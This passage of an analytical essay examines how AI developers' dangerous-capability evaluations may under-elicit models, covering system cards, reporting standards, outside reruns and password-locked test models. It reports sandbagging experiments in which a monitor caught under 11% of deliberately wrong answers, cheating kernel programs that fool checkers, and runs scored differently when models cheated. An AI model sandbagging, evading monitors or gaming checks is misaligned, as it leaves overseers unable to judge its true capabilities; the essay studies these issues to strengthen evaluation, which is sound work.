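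**Improving an existing model.** PostTrainBench Lite is OpenAI's shortened version of PostTrainBench. The agent has one H100, web access and five hours to improve a small open model on a benchmark. OpenAI says it halved the original ten-hour limit and kept only 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

OpenAI did well to disclose that it halved the time limit to five hours, which makes the setup weaker. The shorter limit may not have hurt Astra's results, since agents often stop long before a deadline, or it may have cut off Astra's best training runs. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of evaluation runs that were still improving, or still training a model, when the five hours ended.

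### A stronger harness in the MLE-Bench test

The AI research section covers MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning competitions. Agents may submit up to three times to each competition and see their scores on the test data.

To score its agents' solutions, OpenAI first produced a set of reference solutions that do well on the hidden test data. It made these with what it calls a test-time compute harness, a scaffold that spends extra computation on each problem. It then ran the agents without the harness and ranked each of their solutions against the references. A solution at the 30th percentile beats 30% of the references.

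So OpenAI had a setup good enough to serve as its yardstick, and it scored Astra without that setup. How much this matters depends on which model produced the references, which the text does not say:

- If it was Astra, the percentile is already a rough measure of the elicitation gap. An average at the 30th percentile would mean that the harness usually got a better solution out of the same model.
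- If it was an older model, Astra with the harness might beat nearly all the references, and its published score would say little about how far it could go.

A fair defence of OpenAI's choice is that the harness may have used the hidden test scores to pick its best solutions, which an agent facing a new problem could not do. A comparison would then exaggerate the harness's advantage. Running Astra with the harness on the same 72 problems, and letting it choose its entries without seeing the hidden scores, would test this.

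None of this shows that Astra reaches High. OpenAI did not base its verdict on MLE-Bench alone, and it may have looked at harness results internally. But a reader can now ask the company a precise question, and it could easily publish the number that answers it.

Even complete answers to the checklist would not rule out that the model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately gotten wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, though, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbagged on the AI research tests.

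### Comparing the tests inside one report

A developer's own report is often the best evidence of what a stronger setup would look like. A reader can compare the tests the developer uses to rule out danger with those where it benefits from a high score or was trying hard to find an ability. If the model got more tokens, higher effort or more agents in the second group, the developer should be able to explain why.

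The Astra card shows a large contrast between security and AI research testing. OpenAI's security experts ran Astra in the standard Codex scaffold at Ultra effort, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents, and asked it to break into a widely used browser. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts let it continue, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The only AI research test with a stated time limit gave the agent five hours.

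Hardware needs can explain why OpenAI used fewer agents for AI research than for finding software flaws. Finding flaws takes little hardware, while every training experiment occupies a graphics processor, and 64 sub-agents sharing one H100 would spend most of their time waiting for each other. But hardware doesn't explain why OpenAI named the effort setting in one section and left it out of the other, since raising the effort needs no extra H100s.

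The difference is also the reverse of what is needed, because OpenAI put its best-documented effort into the area where it found the danger. An evaluation meant to rule out a danger needs the stronger setup, since a model's failure is only convincing after a serious effort to make it succeed.

The same card contains methods that OpenAI could use in its AI research tests. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploits, the card plots success against the number of tokens, which lets readers see whether the curve has flattened. On SRE-Bench, where agents work out how programs function without seeing their source code, it reports both pass@1 and pass@4.

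OpenAI's treatment of refusals in biology is the most useful example. On a 60-question test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%), which was below the 80% threshold, and declined to answer 16. OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90.00%, above the threshold.

The upper bound for runs that a token or time limit stopped rests on the same reasoning. OpenAI could use its existing logs to apply this reasoning to deadlines in its AI research tests.

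A reader can also compare the setup a developer used in its tests with the setups it advertises. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds that the job took 1,000 agents, and that more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days on a prototype operating system. If all 1,000 agents on the Fermat proof ran for the full 30 hours, they used 30,000 agent-hours, which is 3,000 times as much as an AI research test that gave one agent ten hours.

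A launch demonstration is good evidence of what a company can afford and knows how to run. A developer that coordinates 1,000 agents for a launch can't reasonably say that it had no way to test its model with more than one. But a demonstration isn't a fair test of ability, because companies choose demonstrations to impress, and staff may have steered the agents or thrown away failed attempts.

Changes to a system card can also show how much work went into a public score. Anthropic reported a multi-agent result for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and later lowered it from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check had flagged 11 answers that the model reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got 8 right. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so losing three answers lowers the score by 0.24 points, which matches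 the correction. For the single-agent version, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so it had evidently tried more than one. Readers can check whether the card's section on AI research shows the same care and a similar search for a good configuration.

### Verdicts that lean on an earlier model

Some rule-outs include almost no settings because they compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already assessed. Anthropic concluded in the Opus 4.8 card that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In July 2026, it described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. It rated Opus 5.5's AI research capabilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, which it had introduced three weeks earlier as its most capable model.

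If a company already uses a stronger model, adding a weaker one hardly changes the danger, but a comparison of the two holds only for the setup that produced it. Suppose an old model scores 45% and a new one 44% with a plain scaffold, against a threshold of 60%. With better memory, the old model might reach 50% and the new one 65%, because models gain different amounts from the same improvement. The comparison also carries over any mistake in the older verdict. If Anthropic under-elicited the earlier model, stating that the new one is about as good repeats the error, even if no one runs a weak test on the new model.

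Zvi raises a related concern about the Mythos 5.2 card, where Anthropic presents its argument about alignment risk as a list of changes since the previous assessment. He likes this format but fears that it encourages the company to dismiss each small change and keep using an argument that is no longer credible.

For AI research, Anthropic gave enough detail about Mythos 5.2 for readers to challenge its conclusion. According to Zvi, the card estimates that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave a factor of 2 or more. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling due to AI, and the company judged that this model did not reach it. Zvi argues that nobody can rule out a factor of 2 from those figures.

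He is right that the interval does not exclude a doubling of overall progress. The threshold concerns only the part of that progress that AI caused, which could be smaller if more staff or computing power also helped. Anthropic would need to show how much smaller. Readers can debate this only because the card includes the interval and the refits rather than just the words "below 2×".

The version of the model tested also matters. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That is a cautious way to judge the released model, but the danger in this area comes from what the company can do internally, and a verdict on the released version does not cover a stronger one that staff may still have. Zvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the final model to stay under the threshold. His only evidence is the difference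 between the two versions, and versions of a model differ for many ordinary reasons.

Outside testing can also appear to support a developer's conclusion more than it does. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 card that external tests "produced findings consistent with this determination", but METR (2026), which tested the model on five tasks, says it did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

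Google DeepMind summarises its frontier safety results in model cards and publishes the full results in separate reports. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, covers machine-learning research as one of four risk areas. A reader who finds no mention of a scaffold or time limit in a Gemini model card should check the separate report before concluding that the company did not disclose them.

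### What the companies' own frameworks promise

A reader can also check whether a developer meets its own standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA. Some of these companies commit to much more on elicitation than others.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is the most demanding of the three largest developers'. OpenAI commits to testing with its highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. In its policy from the same year, Anthropic promises to test without the safety training that could mask an ability, and asks testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. In its looser 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says it seeks to equip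 the model with appropriate scaffolding so that its tests cover the systems people are likely to build.

Much of this wording concerns attackers. OpenAI, for example, aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract. AI research evaluations should instead approximate what the company's own engineers could extract, so a company could argue that the wording wasn't written for those evaluations.

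The Astra card doesn't show that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise. OpenAI says that it tried a variety of scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but its account of the AI research tests doesn't identify the best available scaffold or say that the agents used it. If the harness that OpenAI left out of the MLE-Bench test was one of the best available scaffolds, that test fell short of the promise. OpenAI may have excluded the harness because it relied on hidden scores, but the card doesn't say so, though one sentence would have been enough.

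OpenAI says in the Astra card, as in its framework, that its evaluations give only a lower bound on capability, and adds that longer runs, further training or other scaffolds could bring out more. The bigger problem is that it still concludes that Astra does not reach High, which a lower bound alone cannot show.

That conclusion requires an estimate of how much a better setup would add. OpenAI says in its framework that it takes this uncertainty into account, and it may do so in private. But for the debugging test, the published text includes neither that estimate nor the threshold a reader would need to calculate the margin.

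Frameworks also change, so readers need the version that applied when the test ran. Google DeepMind published its report on Gemini 3 Pro two months after version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1, which groups machine-learning research with misalignment in one section, followed in April 2026. It would be unfair to judge the older report by the newer wording, which the old result may not satisfy.

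A company can keep a promise to elicit its model's capabilities well without publishing the settings that outsiders would need to confirm that it did so.

### Standards for reporting

Researchers have proposed reporting formats that would require developers to disclose more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is the closest to the checklist above. It sets a standard for how model reports should describe dangerous-capability tests and includes a template for developers to fill in. Experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies advised on it.

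When they compared three reports from 2025 against the standard, they found that the detailed elicitation conditions were among the weakest items. Developers described what they had tested better than how hard they had tried to elicit the models' capabilities. In the Astra card, OpenAI likewise explains the AI research tasks clearly but says little about the agents that attempted them.

STREAM covers chemical and biological tests, so the comparison is not direct evidence about AI research. Applying it to AI research would require additions, such as how many graphics processors the agent had. Biology questions don't require any, but the number can determine whether an agent that trains models succeeds. The share of attempts that hit a limit also matters far more for long agent runs than for short answers.

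Audit cards, which Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, focus on the people doing the testing, recording who they were, what access and resources they had, and who could review the result. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 contains much of what such a card would need. METR worked without pay under an agreement with Anthropic and had access to the model for ten business days. It drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Ten days is half the time suggested in the EU's code of practice for most evaluations, which is a good reason to give less weight to any failure METR observed.

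Evaluation cards, proposed in 2026, are another attempt at a common format. With any such format, a developer can fill in every field honestly and still describe a poor setup, such as one short attempt with a bare scaffold and low effort. But a standard can make a poor setup visible, so that a reader doesn't have to infer the number of attempts from the second decimal place of a score.

A standard could also call for measurements that developers don't yet make. The most valuable would be one extra run whenever a developer rules out a capability, with a stronger, disclosed setup on at least a sample of the tasks. Readers could then compare the difference in scores between the two setups with the margin by which the model fell short of the threshold.

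### Stein-Perlman's criticism and the replies

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, made the best-known version of the complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic under-elicited their models and shared too little for outsiders to tell how bad the problem was. He also objected that the companies rarely explain why their results, which often look strong, mean a model is safe.

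He aimed that last objection mainly at biological and cyber tests, so his essay isn't enough to show whether it holds for AI research. The Astra card supports part of the objection for AI research, because OpenAI doesn't explain the value or origin of its debugging threshold in the text.

His two claims about elicitation need different evidence. Anyone can check whether a company shares too little by reading its reports. Showing that it under-elicits requires a second, higher score for the same model, which is harder to find when the company publishes less. The two kernel scores for Opus 4.6 are one clear case of under-elicitation in AI research, though the gap between them did not affect the verdict. The undisclosed settings for Astra may have been generous, so while it is a mistake to accept every low score, it is also a mistake to treat every missing detail as proof of a weak test.

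Companies can make several replies, including confidentiality. OpenAI says the safeguards section of its card is a public summary of an internal report, because the full version contains details that would help attackers. In AI research, the tests themselves can be sensitive. The 41 bugs come from unpublished experiments, and one of OpenAI's kernel tests uses hardware the company designed for itself. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them, since future models might train on the answers.

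This is a good reason to withhold the tasks, but not the settings. A developer could report, for example, that it allowed five attempts per bug at 20 million tokens each, and that 4% of failures hit the limit, without revealing anything about the bugs. OpenAI already separates the two for its browser attack, naming the scaffold, the effort setting and the number of sub-agents while keeping the browser's name and the flaws secret.

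A more serious concern is that disclosure could help competitors. A scaffold that doubles a model's research output is valuable, and a full description would let rivals copy it, so Anthropic's reluctance to describe its experimental kernel scaffold is understandable. But Anthropic did publish the scaffold's score, which readers needed most. Rivals can learn from the score that a better method exists, but not much about how to build it.

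Developers can fairly object that some of the checklist is expensive and slow to complete. Repeating a suite with several budgets can take days on expensive hardware, and a company that releases a model every few weeks has little time. For most rows, however, the team already has the information, because it had to choose the settings before running the test, and the logs contain the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, the excluded runs and the reason each run ended. Only the last row, on stronger setups, requires new experiments, and a developer could limit those to models that score close to a threshold.

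Disclosure can discourage itself by exposing a developer to more criticism. If a company publishes a stronger score than its standard setup produced, critics can cite the measured gap, whereas they can only suspect a gap if it publishes nothing. So much criticism of AI research evaluations, including much of it here, is about Anthropic because Anthropic was open about Opus 4.6. Readers can correct for this by asking every developer for the same facts and giving credit for the answers, even those that reveal a flaw.

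## Rerunning the same model from outside

If a developer doesn't publish a score from a stronger setup, an outsider can try to produce one. Ideally, the outsider would test the same version of the model on the same tasks with the same scoring, and change only the setup. Any difference too large to be luck would then be an elicitation gap. ARC Prize came close when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds and scored it at 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, but ARC Prize owns that test.

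Outsiders can almost never rerun the model on internal AI research evaluations. Developers keep the tasks secret, so people with a better scaffold usually can't try it on them.

### Ways around the secret tasks

The easiest substitute for a developer's internal tests is a set of similar public tasks. An outsider who doubts a kernel score can run the model on public kernel problems with a plain setup and then a stronger one, and see how much the score improves. How well this works depends on the developer. OpenAI built some of its tests for Astra from public benchmarks, such as PostTrainBench, so an outsider can get fairly close to them. Anthropic uses its own suites, so an outsider has to guess which public tasks resemble them.

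Public tasks can also hide a gap. If the model saw the solutions during training, it may do well with any scaffold, and the outsider will wrongly conclude that the scaffold hardly matters.

A developer can instead let an outside evaluator run the secret tasks, on the developer's machines if necessary. The evaluator chooses the scaffold and the budget and reads the transcripts. This is close to the ideal, but the developer decides who gets access and for how long.

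The outsider can also send the scaffold to the developer, who runs it on the secret tasks and returns the results for each one, so the tasks never leave the company. The outsider can't see whether the developer installed the scaffold properly, so both sides should first run it on a few public tasks. If the developer's score on those is much lower than the outsider's, the installation is probably faulty.

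| Design | What may differ besides the setup | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider uses public tasks | Tasks, scoring, safeguards and sometimes the model version | Ordinary paid access |
| Evaluator runs the developer's tasks | Sometimes the model version or safeguards | The tasks and supervised access |
| Developer runs the outsider's scaffold | Very little | Staff time, computing power and results for each task |

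### What a difference between two scores contains

When an outsider's score differs from the developer's, the difference has up to six parts:

observed difference = setup + model version + safeguards + tasks + scoring + chance

Only the first part is the elicitation gap. The others can look like a gap or hide a real one. For example, the developer may have tested an early version of the model, or the outsider's tasks may be easier.

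Scoring can change a result substantially even when the model and the tasks stay the same. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed a fault in its test of how much a model can speed up language-model training. The score depends on how fast the training runs, and earlier tests had used several types of processor. Anthropic retested its older models on one type, averaging about 30 attempts for each. Opus 4.5's result barely moved, from 16.53× to 16.45×, but Opus 4.7's rose from 34.77× to 50.67×. An outsider who had reported 50.67× might easily have attributed the increase to a better scaffold.

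The correction also made the new model's improvement look smaller. Mythos 5 averaged 69.61×, which is 64% more than the 42.42× Anthropic originally published for Mythos Preview, but only 14% more than the corrected 60.81×.

An outsider can separate some of the six parts by running two setups on two sets of tasks. Suppose a developer reports 40% on its secret tasks and an outsider gets 61% on public ones with a different scaffold. The whole 21-point difference might come from easier tasks. Two more scores show how much of it does (all four figures are invented):

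| | Developer's tasks | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's setup | 40% | 48% |
| Outsider's setup | 52% | 61% |

On the developer's tasks, the outsider's setup adds 12 points, and this is the gap that matters for the threshold. With the developer's setup, the model scores 8 points higher on the public tasks, so those tasks are easier. The remaining 1 point comes from the outsider's setup adding 13 points on the public tasks instead of 12.

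The outsider needs the developer's help to measure the 52% directly, but can estimate it alone. If the developer has described its setup in enough detail to rebuild it, the outsider can run both setups on the public tasks, measure the 13-point gain and add it to the reported 40%. This gives an estimate of 53%, only one point too high. The estimate assumes that the gain carries over from the public tasks to the developer's, which a developer who dislikes the result will probably dispute. The outsider can respond by repeating the comparison on other public sets. Gains of 11 to 15 points across four sets would be much more convincing than gains ranging from 0 to 30.

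Running two setups also helps when safeguards or different hardware lower the outsider's scores. If both scores fall by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. If the outsider runs only one setup and compares its score with the developer's published score, the drop changes the difference between them.

### Luck, and the value of using the same tasks

Suppose one setup solves 20 of 50 tasks (40%) and another solves 26 of a different 50 (52%). The standard error of the difference is

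√(0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 50) ≈ 0.099

or about 10 percentage points. A lead of 12 points is therefore only 1.2 standard errors. If the setups were equally good, the second would still lead by at least this much about one time in nine.

Giving both setups the same 50 tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because neither can get an easier set. Statisticians call this pairing. The tasks that both setups solve, or that neither solves, don't help to decide which is better, so only the tasks on which they disagree count. If the stronger setup alone solves b tasks and the weaker one alone solves c, out of n, the standard error is

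√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In each row below, the scores are still 40% and 52%:

| Solved only by the stronger setup | Solved only by the weaker setup | Standard error | Chance of a split at least this lopsided if the setups are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4.6 points | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 6.1 points | 5.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 10.1 points | 16% |

The first row gives good evidence that one setup is better, and the last gives almost none. Pairing results by task helps most when the setups mostly succeed on the same tasks, which is likely if they run the same model.

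To match a rerun to a developer's original test, an outsider needs the original result for each task. The developer could publish these results under code numbers, without revealing anything about the tasks, and give the evaluator a key showing which number belongs to which task.

### METR's kernel-engineering study

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from February 2025, is the clearest public example of outsiders getting more out of models on AI research tasks. The models are now very old, so the speedups are only of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

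The first result came from academics, who, unlike a developer, had no threshold to stay below. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025), by a team from Stanford and Princeton, tested whether models could write faster versions of 250 pieces of machine-learning code. In the main test, a model saw one example of the format and got one try at each task. Even the best models wrote a correct and faster program for fewer than 20% of the tasks.

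METR thought that this testing had been far too cheap, at less than $1 per problem. It built a scaffold called KernelAgent, which works on eight attempts at a time. When an attempt finishes, the agent chooses a starting point for the next one from the finished programs and the original code, based partly on speed, so that it can build on its best ideas. It runs every program to check it and gives the model documentation for two specialised programming languages. Most models got 300 attempts per problem, but o1 got only 40 because it cost eight times as much. METR spent up to $35 per agent, compared with around $1 in the original work, and the whole project took about four weeks of an engineer's time.

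For each task, METR took the fastest correct program, or the original code if no program beat it, so no task could have a speedup below 1. It then averaged the speedups with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers, so speedups of 1, 1 and 8 average to 2.

The best results from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 averaged a speedup of 1.05 with the original study's agents. METR reports that the same three models reached 1.81 with KernelAgent. METR calls this 15 times higher, which makes sense only if it is comparing the gains above 1, roughly 81% and 5%.

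METR gives the same figure of 1.81 for o3-mini alone, a newer model that the original study did not include. The match may be a coincidence. But if METR used o3-mini's figure for the older models by mistake, part of the gain came from a better model, and the study doesn't show how much the scaffold added.

METR also changed the tasks, the timing method and the graphics processor at the same time. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks, some because a program could cheat by storing the answer, and added 14 based on newer AI models such as DeepSeek-V3. It used an H100 instead of an L40S, and Ouyang and colleagues had already shown that the processor affects results. On the middle of their three task levels, the same programs from one model beat the original code on 36% of tasks with an L40S and on 47% with an A10G.

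Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind KernelBench, disagreed with some of METR's choices about tasks. Its *KernelBench v0.1* repaired many of the faulty tasks but kept some that METR had rejected, because people do run such code. The group also found that dozens of tasks took only microseconds on an H100, so the fixed delay in starting a program can hide the difference between a fast program and a slow one.

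The original study contains a cleaner test of the setup than METR's comparison. Ouyang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 100 tries at each task instead of one, and the share of middle-level tasks on which it beat the original code rose from 4% to 37%. They also let models read error messages and timings and then revise their work, which raised the share on that level from 36% to 72%. They had therefore found much of the gap themselves, though someone who quoted only their headline result of under 20% would have missed it.

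METR concluded that the original testing had "only elicited a small fraction of models' capabilities", and that its own result was probably an underestimate too. The speedup was still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. METR also trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best programs, which closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini on the newly added tasks, though there were few of these tasks.

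But METR did not conclude that models could replace kernel engineers. Its agents never wrote a kernel as sophisticated as the best public ones written by experts, and they failed to adapt one of these, FlashAttention 2, to new constraints. So a rerun can expose a large elicitation gap without overturning the developer's conclusion, if that conclusion is about whether models can do a whole job rather than about their score.

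METR kept KernelAgent's code private as a precaution against speeding up AI development, but it published the tasks and the best programs the agent wrote. Anyone with an H100 can time those programs and confirm the speedups without knowing how the agent found them. Other outsiders who want to keep a scaffold secret could also publish their tasks and best programs.

Outsiders would need to check the programs for cheating first, because a thorough search finds loopholes as well as good programs. Some programs compute nothing and pass because the checker reads a correct answer left in memory. METR removed one result that it believed came from this trick. Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing each result with the physical limit of the hardware. An H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices at a common level of precision, so a program that appears faster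 must be cheating or have been timed wrongly.

### Beating a developer's own score

There seems to be no clear public case of outsiders running the same model on the tasks from a developer's internal AI research evaluation and getting a higher score. This is weak evidence that developers test well, because outsiders couldn't produce such a case while the tasks stay secret, even if every developer's setup were poor.

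Anthropic has published a result that gives outsiders a good lead on possible under-elicitation. When Anthropic repeated its language-model training test, Opus 4.8 averaged a speedup of 32.64×, well below the 50.67× of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, the transcripts show that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had the ability but did not use it consistently.

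An outsider could test that explanation on a public task such as the NanoGPT speedrun, using one scaffold that lets the model stop at any point and another that makes it continue for a fixed number of rounds. If continuing helps Opus 4.8 much more than Opus 4.7, the standard setup probably under-elicited the newer model. METR's five-day speedrun tests suggest that Opus 4.8 can make progress over long runs when a scaffold keeps it working. The result wouldn't change any safety verdict, since even 32.64× is far above the test's 4× threshold, but it would show how much an ordinary scaffold can under-elicit a recent model.

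### When the outsider's setup is in doubt

Outsiders can under-elicit a model too, especially when they have little time. In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on its own autonomy and AI research tasks. Neither did better than the best public model METR had tested before, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the models' abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's period of access ended. These reservations were more important than the scores, which OpenAI could have cited as reassurance.

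A failure is spurious if it results from a problem in the test setup, such as a broken tool, rather than from a lack of ability. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious. Fixing the scaffold and rerunning the task is safer than assuming that the model would have succeeded.

In 2026, METR ran an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. In a passage reproduced in Anthropic's system card, METR still judges the model probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It based this partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, and it wanted more time and evidence for a confident assessment. Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent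 with its own conclusion, as it later did with Opus 5.5, but the findings add little independent support.

Sometimes the developer gets a higher score than the outside tester. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The two published scores were not enough to tell which of these differences, or what mixture of them, caused the gap. If this had been a rule-out evaluation, Epoch's lower score would have been no reason to trust a claim that the model was weak.

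METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and only the scoring differed. If a developer used the strictest rule and an outsider the most lenient, the outsider would seem to have found a large elicitation gap. Both sides should agree on how to score cheating before a rerun, or publish the result under each rule, as METR did.

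### Claude Fable 5's limits on model development

In June 2026, Anthropic created a new obstacle for outsiders who want to rerun AI research evaluations when it released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to selected partners. The safeguards on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology, and requests to help develop frontier AI models. Anthropic included the last category because it was worried about helping other companies build dangerous models without adequate protections.

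At first, users could not see when the safeguards on model development were active. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the system card's original wording. For requests about cybersecurity or biology, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and the user received a notice. For requests about frontier model development, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made it less effective without telling the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal signals as it worked (steering vectors) and adding a small amount of extra training.

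Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That low overall rate doesn't mean the risk is low for someone running an AI research evaluation, who sends exactly the kind of request the safeguards might catch. Anthropic's examples of such requests were building systems for a model's initial training, spreading training across many machines and designing AI chips. A tester working on similar tasks could have recorded a low score for Fable 5 with nothing in the logs to explain it.

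The policy lasted about two days. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they already did in the other areas. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could aim them more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false alarms. Visible safeguards take longer, it said, because people can probe them for weaknesses, so they have to be robust.

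On June 11, two days after the card was published, Anthropic recorded in its changelog that it had rewritten the introduction's description of the safeguards to match the new behaviour. It also deleted a footnote about how well-behaved models were under the old version, and removed the word "further" from another passage to make clear that these safeguards no longer differed in kind from the rest. It kept a short account of the old version in the chapter on model welfare, saying only that the safeguards modified the model's capabilities while it was running. A later copy of the card lists a second round of corrections, made on June 25, none of which concerned these safeguards.

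The current card therefore no longer includes the original list of methods. Anyone who tested Fable 5 in its first days needs that list to interpret their results, so outsiders should save a copy of the system card on the day they run a test.

The visible version is much better for testers, if they set up their access correctly. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request automatically goes to Opus 4.8. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but a customer can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Testers should leave that option off, because otherwise they will measure a mixture of two models, and they should record every block.

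With a record of the blocks, testers can bound the score as they would for runs that hit a token or time limit. For example, if the safeguards blocked 15% of all runs and the score is 40% with every blocked run counted as a failure, the score without safeguards lies between 40% and 55%. This assumes that the safeguards did not affect the other runs, which testers could not have assumed under the hidden version.

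Anthropic gives one example of how much switching models can lower a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The safeguards had switched 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8 partway through. With 445 attempts each, the 3.7-point difference has a standard error of up to 2.3 points from chance alone, so the true drop could be close to zero or twice as large. Opus 4.8 is a good substitute on this benchmark, where it scores 82.7%, but it would be a poor one on Anthropic's language-model training task, where its average speedup is less than half of Mythos 5's.

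False alarms make the problem worse, especially for strong setups. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had deliberately made its safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). If each request has a one in a thousand chance of setting off a false alarm, a run of 100 requests has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a search that makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance. A tester could find no difference between a simple scaffold and a more thorough one only because the safeguards interrupted the thorough one more often.

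A low outside score for Fable 5 on an AI research task is therefore weak evidence about the underlying model, but a high score is still informative. If an outsider got a higher score from Fable 5 than Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 on the same tasks with the same scoring, the safeguards would make the result more impressive.

Outsiders can also lose access to a model. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page in the software company Bike4Mind's documentation, a US export-control directive ended access to both versions on June 12, and Anthropic was working to restore it. If so, outsiders had only three days to test Fable 5 before the interruption, and the safeguards on model development were hidden for most of that time.

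The simplest remedy would be to exempt trusted testers from the safeguards meant for Anthropic's competitors. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 before its release, and Anthropic already makes exceptions in other fields. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it described a programme that gives vetted life scientists a version with looser biology safeguards, and said that one for cybersecurity would follow soon. A similar programme for independent testers of AI research would let them rerun public tasks on the model that Anthropic's own staff use.

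## Testing the elicitation method on a known hidden ability

If a model still scores low when rerun with a better setup, it may lack the ability, or both setups may have missed it. Testers can learn more from a positive control, a trial on a case where they already know the right answer. A chemist checks a test for lead by running it on a sample that contains lead. Similarly, a developer can take a model that has an ability it doesn't show by default, apply its usual elicitation method, and measure how much of the ability the method reveals.

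### The recovery rate

The result is a single fraction:

recovery rate = (elicited − default) / (known − default)

The default score comes from a plain test, the known score from a setup that reliably brings out the hidden ability, and the elicited score from the developer's method. Suppose a test model solves 20% of a set of tasks by default and 60% when the testers unlock the ability. If the developer's engineers reach a score of 50% without knowing how to unlock it, they have recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 75%.

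The hidden ability has to make a large difference to the score. If it adds only 4 points on a set of 100 tasks, four lucky successes look like a perfect recovery. Testers should also apply the method to an ordinary model with nothing hidden, because elicitation often raises such models' scores too.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a convenient test model, the password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a set phrase and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. Testing the model with the phrase gives the known score, and the people doing the elicitation do not use the phrase.

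The models were small, and the results are now mostly of historical interest. Fine-tuning (further training) on correct worked answers was very effective. One worked answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.

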